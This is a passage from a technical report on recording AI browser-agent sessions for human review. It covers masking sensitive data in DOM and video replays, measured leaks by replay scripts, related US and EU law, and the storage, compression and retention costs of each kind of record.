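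Even if a recorder masks every option in a question, the position of the selected one can reveal the answer. Dynatrace gives the example of a question about religion or gender. Dynatrace can also hide interactions with the options, but then a reviewer can't see that the agent selected anything.

### Masking screenshots and video

An image has no selectors, so software has to locate the pixels to hide. It can get the position of a sensitive element from the browser and cover that area, or use text recognition to search each frame for patterns such as card numbers. The third option is to pause the recording. PostHog's recorder for Android apps saves masked screenshots, while its web recorder masks the DOM.

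A missed frame leaks an image. If the page scrolls between the position lookup and the capture, the cover lands on the wrong part of the page. Text recognition also has many chances to fail. Suppose it finds a card number in 99% of frames, and the number is on the screen for five seconds of a video with 10 frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 frames shows the number is:

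1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Software can reduce this risk by covering the same area in neighbouring frames. It should use a solid block, because an attacker can sometimes recover blurred text by blurring likely values and comparing the results.

A missed selector in a DOM recording exposes one field, often in every session, as text that anyone can search and copy. A DOM recording can also leak hidden fields that never appear in a video. When masking misses a video frame, the frame shows everything on the screen at that moment, including items that nobody thought to mask, though it may expose only a tenth of a second of one session.

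### What the reviewer loses

Privacy masking conflicts with review because the steps that involve the most sensitive data are often the ones where a mistake does the most harm. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the reviewer needs to see the account number it typed. Cloudflare's replays mask every input field by default, so they can't show whether the agent typed the wrong number or the site changed a correct one.

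A value masked in the replay may still appear elsewhere in the record. Cloudflare's network log includes the data that the browser sent, where available, so a submitted account number could appear there in plain text. It could also appear in the agent's action log, in the model's stored input or on a confirmation page. These copies help an authorised reviewer, but they mean that masking only the replay protects much less than it seems to. The network log's headers can also contain cookies that keep a user logged in, and anyone who copies one may be able to use the account until the cookie expires.

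Stopping the video during sensitive actions, as Kernel suggests, removes more from the record, leaving no footage of them to steal or to review. If one recording ends at a shopping basket and the next begins at a receipt, a reviewer can't see which card was used or whether a person or the agent pressed "Pay".

If an action log continues through the pause and records handovers between the agent and a person, it can show who acted without storing the card number.

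### The Princeton study of replay scripts

Research on websites' replay tools shows how often masking fails. *No boundaries*, a 2017 study by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan at Princeton, examined seven companies' recording scripts. The researchers visited the home page and five other pages on each of the 50,000 most popular sites. They inserted a unique value into each page and checked whether it reached another company's server. Where a script sent a lot of data but they could not detect the value, they added 200 kB to the page and looked for a matching increase in what the script sent.

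They found the seven services recording on 482 sites. This was a minimum, because many services record only a sample of visits. The researchers then installed scripts from six of the companies on test pages and studied several live sites. They found four main problems:

- Scripts excluded password fields but could miss a password in an ordinary text field, which some mobile-friendly login forms use.
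- Automatic rules missed other sensitive input. FullStory masked card numbers only in fields with a particular attribute. The clothing shop Bonobos lacked it, so the script sent full card details, letter by letter, as customers typed.
- None of the services masked displayed text by default. Site owners had to label it themselves.
- Three services played recordings back over unencrypted connections, which exposed the recordings to attackers on the network.

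The pharmacy chain Walgreens had masked many fields by hand. On a prescription page, it hid the patient's name but not the name of the drug. An earlier page in the same recording had leaked the patient's name, so anyone with the recording could link the patient to the drug. An agent's session can leak data in the same way, because it often passes through many pages for one customer.

The researchers also found that masks with one symbol per character revealed the length of a password. They recommended masking all input by default, as Cloudflare now does, but warned that displayed text would still leak. Companies may have since fixed these specific faults, but the general problem remains because masking still depends on rules that match the page.

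### Later measurements

In *Website operators are in the dark about privacy violations by third-party scripts* (2018), Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan described a list of 8,000 sites where they had observed replay scripts recording user data. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study found replay services had collected passwords on more than 50 sites.

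Munir and colleagues tested 15,000 sites with software that filled in forms without submitting them, then searched the network traffic for the typed text, including encoded and hashed versions. Scripts from other companies listened for keystrokes on 38.52% of the sites. On 3.18%, a script sent typed data to another company's server.

| Typed data sent | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Text from a form | 2.09% |
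| Email address | 1.09% |
| Phone number | 0.15% |
| Password | 0.01% |

The gap between 38.52% and 3.18% suggests that most of these scripts use keystrokes for something else, such as keyboard shortcuts, or send them in a form the researchers couldn't detect. The study doesn't directly update the Princeton one, because it covers advertising and analytics scripts as well as session replay, and counts only scripts that listen for keys going down or up. A recorder that listens for changes to a field, as rrweb does, could send the same text without being counted.

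### Wiretap suits and European rules

In the United States, website visitors have sued companies under wiretapping laws for recording them without consent. Many cases depend on whether the visitor suffered a concrete injury, which a plaintiff must show to sue in federal court.

Two appeals courts have reached different results on different facts. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (Rakoff, 2025), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit by a woman who had browsed for pet supplies. A screenshot in her own complaint showed that masking had removed the street number and postcode from an address. The Third Circuit's ruling in *In re: BPS Direct* (Freeman, 2026) concerned eight visitors to the Bass Pro Shops and Cabela's websites. Two had made purchases and alleged that the software had captured their payment details, which the court took to mean full card numbers. The court let those two continue their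 suit, but not the six who had only browsed. Later that month, the same court rejected a suit against Spirit Airlines for lack of a concrete injury, according to *Spirit Airlines Win Confirmed in Website Tracking Privacy Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

In these decisions, the courts ruled on who can sue, not on whether the recordings were illegal. The lawyers Hall and Wiese write in *Third Circuit Raises the Stakes for Session Replay Technology* that the Third Circuit's decision is in direct tension with the Ninth Circuit's in the pet-supplies case, but that case did not involve a card number. They advise companies to mask sensitive fields and consider turning off replay on pages that contain them.

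California's wiretapping provision, section 631, prohibits reading a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved. Courts disagree about when replay software does this. In April 2025, a federal court ruled for the insurer Prudential because the data became readable only after the software had stored and reassembled it, according to Inside Class Actions (2026). Two months later, the Ninth Circuit revived a section 631 claim against the retailer Bloomingdale's, according to Duane Morris' *U.S. Court of Appeals Ninth Circuit Reversal Expands Potential Liability* (2025).

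California's SB 690, signed on 30 September 2026, ended a popular type of suit. Private plaintiffs can no longer sue over websites and apps under the state's rules on "pen registers", devices that log the details of communications rather than their contents, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). The law applies retroactively, going back two years. It leaves section 631, the wiretapping provision, unchanged, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The governor asked legislators to revisit other parts of the wider privacy act, which Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, take to mean that provision. A federal judge in California has let a wiretapping claim proceed against a laser hair removal chain over health information shared with Google, Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*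 reports.

None of these cases involved an AI agent. A court might treat an operator that records its own browser differently from a shop that records its visitors. But a recording of an agent working in a customer support system can capture messages from customers who never agreed to be recorded.

In Europe, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. An operator would therefore need a reason to keep an unmasked recording if a masked one would be enough. European regulators appear to have published no guidance in 2025 or 2026 specifically on recordings of agent sessions. Munir and colleagues note that the GDPR has been difficult to enforce and that there is no wiretapping law at the European level.

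### Hiding a value while keeping the evidence

Suppose an agent has to enter the account number 20481637 but swaps the last two digits and types 20481673. How much a reviewer can learn depends on what the recorder stored:

| Stored | What the reviewer can tell |
|---|---|
| A fixed row of asterisks | The agent typed something |
| "8 digits" | The number had the right length |
| A keyed hash | The number was wrong |
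| An encrypted original | The last two digits were swapped, once someone grants access |

When masking happens at viewing time, the recorder keeps the original and the player masks it for most viewers. Dynatrace can do this, and it lets users with a special permission replay sessions without the playback masks. A new playback rule also applies to old recordings, which helps if someone discovers a leak. However, anyone who breaks into the storage may get the originals. Datadog avoids this risk by masking replay data before it leaves the browser, but nobody can reverse that masking later for an investigation.

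The operator can store a masked copy for everyday review and encrypt the original with a separate key for each session. A reviewer who needs the original requests the key, a second person approves the request, and the system logs it. This keeps the most evidence, and a thief who copies only the files can't read the originals. The main remaining risk is that approved reviewers can photograph or copy what they see. The log shows who opened the recording, but only after they have seen the data.

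**Keyed hashes.** A keyed hash is a code computed from a value v and a secret key k:

h = HMAC(k, v)

A keyed hash is always the same for the same value and key, so a reviewer who knows the correct account number can have the system hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. A match is very strong evidence that the agent typed the right number. A mismatch shows that the text differed, but not how. Even an extra space causes a mismatch, so the software should remove harmless formatting differences before it computes the hash.

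The key is essential because typed values are often easy to guess. There are only 100 million eight-digit numbers, so a computer that tests a billion ordinary hashes a second can try them all in a tenth of a second. A thief without the key can't do this, but someone who can ask the system for hashes can still test guesses. *Privacy-Preserving Script Sharing in GUI-based Programming-by-Demonstration Systems* (2020), which uses server-computed hashes to find and mask personal text in recorded phone tasks, counters this attack by blocking users who submit suspicious requests. A recorder can also include the session and field in each hash, so that nobody can link a customer's sessions by matching hashes.

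Storing only a masked value's length and type, such as "8 digits", is simpler and can show that a field was empty or that a name was typed into a phone number field. But it can't distinguish £100 from £900, and recorders should not store the length of a password.

A reviewer almost never needs to see the password an agent used to log in. The automation software can fill it in from a password store and log only which saved credential it used and whether the login succeeded. The reviewer can then check that the agent used the right account. The operator still has to remove passwords and login cookies from the network log and delete any accidental copies sooner than the rest of the recording.

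An operator can also reduce how much personal data reaches the recorder. For *TEC* (2026), the dataset of human browsing recorded with rrweb, participants used a separate browser profile with no earlier personal data, and the software recorded only during tasks. An agent with its own profile and accounts would be less likely to expose someone's saved addresses or private messages, so reviewers could see more of its session unmasked.

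## What does each kind of record cost to capture, store and keep?

On ordinary pages, an hour-long session of 200 steps takes up an estimated 100 MB as screenshots, 135 MB as video and 8 MB as a compressed DOM recording. The 8 MB excludes the images and fonts that a replay loads, and constant movement on a page can make the DOM recording larger than the video.

### Estimating the size of a session

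The size of each record depends on a few quantities:

- Screenshots take n × s, where n is the number of images and s is their average size.
- Video takes b × t / 8 bytes, where b is the bit rate per second and t is the length in seconds.
- A DOM recording takes c × (p × f + r × t). Here p is the number of full snapshots, f is the size of each, r is the rate at which changes add data, and c is the fraction left after compression.

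The example assumes one 0.5 MB screenshot per step and video at 300 kilobits a second. The agent opens 40 pages, each with a 1 MB full DOM snapshot, and DOM changes add another 0.2 MB a minute. Compression reduces text to 15% of its original size. The table also includes one accessibility tree per step, each 50,000 characters long, the limit used in *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a paper on agent design.

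| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 200 × 0.5 MB | 100 MB |
| Video | 300 kb/s × 3,600 s / 8 | 135 MB |
| DOM recording | 0.15 × (40 × 1 MB + 0.2 MB × 60) | 7.8 MB |
| Accessibility trees | 0.15 × 200 × 0.05 MB | 1.5 MB |

Published figures support the screenshot estimate. According to HyperAI's *AgentNet Desktop Operation Task Dataset*, the desktop recordings that Wang and colleagues collected for OpenCUA total 184.56 GB for about 22,600 tasks. That is 8.2 MB per task, or 0.44 MB per step at an average of 18.6 steps per task. The images are smaller than this if the total includes much other data.

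The video figure could be several times higher or lower. Cisco's *What is the average size for an hour long Network-Based Recording?* puts shared-desktop recordings at 110 MB an hour in an older format and says MP4 files are about 50% larger, or about 165 MB. In *How I Recorded 10 Hours of My Screen in 3 MB*, Zhou, a developer, estimates that full HD video at 30 frames a second takes 5 to 10 MB a minute, or 300 to 600 MB an hour. Zhou's recorder makes a time-lapse, which is far smaller but can easily miss a message that appears for a few seconds.

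For DOM recordings, New Relic reports an average of 5.3 MB per replay in *Additional information*, but doesn't give the average length. Datadog expects a maximum of 100 kB a minute, or 6 MB an hour. The size of a full snapshot varies widely. Lightrun reproduces a test by an rrweb developer in which a real recording with one large snapshot took 2.1 MB before compression. In *Beyond Pixels* (2025), a study of shortened DOM snapshots for agents, 42% of the original snapshots exceeded 128,000 tokens (the units in which models read text), or about 0.5 MB at four characters per token.

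The weakest assumption is that compression reduces the DOM recording to 15% of its original size. If compression left 30% instead, the recording would take 15.6 MB, still much less than the video.

### Why screen video compresses well but small text suffers

Most of a screen stays the same from one moment to the next, and much of it is plain background. In their paper on *StreamEmbed*, a system for searching screenshots, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided screen recordings into small blocks of pixels. Between 67% and 77% of the blocks matched a neighbouring block or had not changed since the previous image, compared with 6% to 19% in natural video.

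A video encoder can store an unchanged block of pixels as an instruction to copy it from the previous frame, which isn't possible with separate image files. At 10 frames a second, the video in the example has 36,000 frames, but it is only 35% larger than the 200 screenshots.

*Adapting Learned Image Codecs to Screen Content via Adjustable Transformations* (2024) describes two further tools that newer video standards have for screens. One copies a matching block from elsewhere in the same frame, which suits repeated icons and table borders. The other stores a short list of colours and, for each pixel, a number that picks a colour from the list. An 8×8 block with four colours then needs 224 bits (96 for the list and 128 for the pixels), compared with 1,536 if each pixel stored its full 24-bit colour. H.264, which Browserbase uses, has neither tool.

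Small text loses the most detail when the whole picture changes at once. Video at 300 kilobits a second has 37.5 kB for each second, so a new page that would take 500 kB as a lossless screenshot would use more than 13 seconds' worth of data. The encoder therefore discards fine detail, including the thin strokes that distinguish an "8" from a "3". The text usually sharpens if the page stays still, but the agent may have moved on by then. Most video also stores colour at half the width and height of the picture, which blurs coloured text further.

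*A Technical Overview of AV1* (2020), which describes one of the newer video standards, notes that copying blocks within a frame requires turning off the filters that normally smooth the picture. This does little harm to text but can leave visible faults in photographs, so an encoder has to decide whether to copy blocks based on what the page contains.

### How DOM recordings shrink

A DOM recording repeats the same node numbers, attribute names and style classes thousands of times. Compression removes much of this repetition, but only within each block of data it compresses. Amplitude used to compress each event separately, then switched to compressing events in batches. In a test of 20 sessions from one application, the switch made most recordings another 22% to 24% smaller, and those with the most DOM activity up to 36% smaller.

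A more compact file format saves less space when recordings are also compressed. *A Binary RRWeb Encoding Format* reports that its format made recordings 50% to 80% smaller before compression, but only 10% to 20% smaller when both versions were compressed with gzip, because gzip had already removed most of the same repetition.

Storing shared files once, as Playwright's traces do, can save more space. If 40 pages use the same 300 kB stylesheet, storing it once takes 0.3 MB instead of 12 MB.

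Much of the remaining reduction in size comes from leaving out images and other files. In a benchmark from Sentry's *Replay Performance Overhead*, the browser uploaded 272.51 kB with the recorder running but downloaded 8.07 MB to display the pages. Storing everything the browser downloaded would have made the record about 30 times larger, although some of that was code a replay doesn't need.

### When a DOM recording outgrows video

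The size of a video depends mainly on how much of the picture changes, while the size of a DOM recording depends on how many elements change and how often. BrowserStack warns that DOM recordings can take more storage than video on pages with heavy animation, many elements, inline styles or a lot of graphics. Cloudflare names live data feeds as another cause of large DOM recordings. rrweb's *Optimize The Storage Size* also mentions long lists and complex vector drawings.

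Suppose a trading page updates 300 prices ten times a second, and each change takes 100 bytes. That produces 300 kB of events a second, or 45 kB after compression to 15%. An hour of these events takes 162 MB, more than the 135 MB video. Such repetitive events may compress better, but doubling the number of prices would cancel the gain.

A very large page is less of a problem by itself, because the recorder usually stores it once. A 5 MB table compresses to 0.75 MB. But if the recorder takes a new full snapshot every 20 seconds to limit replay errors, it stores the table 180 times an hour, which also comes to 135 MB.

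rrweb recommends blocking parts of the page or recording some events less often. Both methods reduce the size by discarding evidence. Blocking a price ticker is reasonable if the agent is filling in a holiday request, but not if it is buying shares. Some recorders simply stop. Sentry's adds a warning to the replay when 750 nodes change at once and ends the recording at 10,000.

### Is DOM replay 90% smaller than video?

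Scrapeless, which sells cloud browsers, says its rrweb recordings are 90% smaller than video files, but gives no measurements. In the one-hour example, the DOM recording is 94% smaller than the video, so the claim is plausible for ordinary pages.

How much storage a DOM recording saves over video depends heavily on the comparison. On the trading page, the DOM recording is 20% larger than the video. If the operator also saves 60 MB of images, fonts and stylesheets so that the replay keeps working, the ordinary session grows from 7.8 MB to 67.8 MB, and the saving falls to about 50%. A time-lapse like Zhou's would be smaller than almost any DOM recording.

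Zhang, Zhan and colleagues say that using rrweb for their TEC dataset took significantly less storage than screenshots, but they give no sizes either. No published test appears to record the same agent sessions both ways and report the size of each.

At New Relic's example price of $0.40 per gigabyte, an average replay costs about a fifth of a cent. New Relic suggests sampling sessions to control the bill. In its example, recording 5% of a million sessions costs $106, while recording all of them would cost $2,120. That saving is a weak reason to leave sessions unrecorded if the agent spends money.

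### Encoding only what people watch

Turning frames into video takes processing power, most of which is wasted if nobody watches. People replay only about 8% of sessions, so Browserbase's system can encode the first 30 seconds of each one and leave the rest until someone watches. Having the first 30 seconds ready lets playback start at once.

If w is the share of sessions watched and T is the length in seconds, the average amount encoded is:

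30 + w × (T − 30)

For an hour-long session, that is 30 + 0.08 × 3,570, or about 316 seconds instead of 3,600, which saves 91% of the encoding. This assumes that the system encodes the whole session if anyone watches it. Encoding only the parts a viewer opens would save more. Short sessions benefit less. For a one-minute session, the average is 32 seconds, a saving of 46%.

This takes more storage, because the system has to keep the original frames until someone watches or the recording expires. If Chrome sends 1,000 frames of 0.5 MB during the hour, they take 500 MB, almost four times the size of the finished video. Browserbase doesn't publish the number of frames. Viewers may also have to wait briefly when they jump to a part that the system hasn't encoded.

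The saving shrinks as people or models watch more of the sessions. PostHog, which also reports that almost none of its customers' recordings are watched, now converts DOM replays into video for AI models to review and has produced about 3.5 million videos. Its first converter played each replay at eight times normal speed while a separate program captured the picture. When the machine was busy, the videos froze or skipped, and the same recording could produce videos of different lengths. The current version controls the clock inside the page and advances it by one frame only after capturing the previous one.

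This lets an operator store the smaller record and make a video later, but the video has the same gaps as the replay.

### Load on the browser during capture

The best published figures for DOM recording come from Sentry's benchmark, last updated in September 2023. Sentry ran the test 50 times on a laptop, using one of its most complex data tables. Adding the recorder raised the median total blocking time, which measures how long scripts keep the page from responding, from 2,663 to 3,037 milliseconds. Average memory use hardly changed. On four simpler pages, the recorder added about 100 milliseconds. Rollbar's *The Performance Impact of Session Replay Scripts* cites a test by Highlight in which processor use rose by 20% to 25% during recording.

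Comparable figures for pixel recording come from phone apps. Sentry's recorder for mobile apps takes one screenshot a second and compresses the images into video, according to its *Replay Performance Overhead*. Sentry's *Performance Overhead* reports that on an iPhone 14 Pro, processor use rose from 4% to 13% and the frame rate fell from 55 to 53 frames a second. On an older Android phone, Sentry measured a rise in processor use from 36% to 42%.

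These tests used different devices and tasks, so they don't show which method is lighter in an agent's browser. The methods also load the browser differently, since a DOM recorder competes with the page's own scripts, while a screencast makes the browser produce and send images. In the example, 1,000 frames would average about 1.1 megabits a second over the hour.

Making screenshots searchable by appearance takes further processing, which can run after the session. In tests by Ko and colleagues on a laptop's graphics processor, a standard model took 2.33 seconds per screenshot, or almost eight minutes for 200. Their method skips repeated blocks and reuses earlier results for unchanged ones. On an agent's screenshots, it took 0.63 seconds per image with little loss of accuracy.

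### How long to keep each record

Cloudflare deletes recordings 30 days after the session ends and limits each to two hours. Browserbase records every session by default and keeps the recordings for 31 days, according to its *Introducing the Session Replay API*. With 1,000 one-hour sessions a day, 31 days of video at the example rate would take about 4.2 TB, while 30 days of DOM recordings would take 0.23 TB.

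A month is enough to investigate most crashes, but some mistakes take longer to notice. If an agent signs up for an annual plan instead of a monthly one, the customer may not realize until it renews.

Tiered retention keeps everything for a short time and a smaller record for longer. The table is for a hypothetical operator that records 1,000 sessions a day, each with 243 MB of screenshots, video and DOM events. After 30 days, the operator keeps 5% of sessions in full. For each of the others, it keeps only the action log and 20 screenshots from around the most important steps, which total about 10 MB.

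| Age of session | What the operator keeps | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Everything | 7.3 TB |
| 31 days to one year | Everything, for 5% of sessions | 4.1 TB |
| 31 days to one year | Log and 20 screenshots, for the rest | 3.2 TB |

The total is 14.6 TB, compared with 88.6 TB for keeping everything for a year. Storing each tier separately makes deletion simpler. PostHog's *Session replay architecture* describes writing recordings to different locations based on how long the customer keeps them.

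Choosing the 5% is the difficult part. Sessions with purchases, complaints or failed checks are obvious candidates, but the operator also needs a random sample because silent failures trigger none of these. A complaint about a session should also stop its automatic deletion.

The DOM recording's small size is a reason to keep it the longest. Without saved files, though, it also deteriorates the most over time, because the images it links to can change or disappear, while a screenshot looks the same after a year.

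A text summary is smaller still. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) used fixed rules to summarise one person's computer use, reducing a day of captured window titles, web addresses and times from 126,812 tokens to 1,469. With the summary and a list of time spent in each application, two models correctly answered 98.4% of 64 questions about the person's days. When the models wrote their own summaries, they scored 66.1% and 80.4%.

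Most of the questions concerned times and applications, which the rules had already calculated. Such a summary is a good way to find an old session, but it leaves out typed text by default, so it couldn't show whether an agent entered the wrong account number. Each entry in Iyamu's summary links to the original data, and the links stop working once the operator deletes that data.
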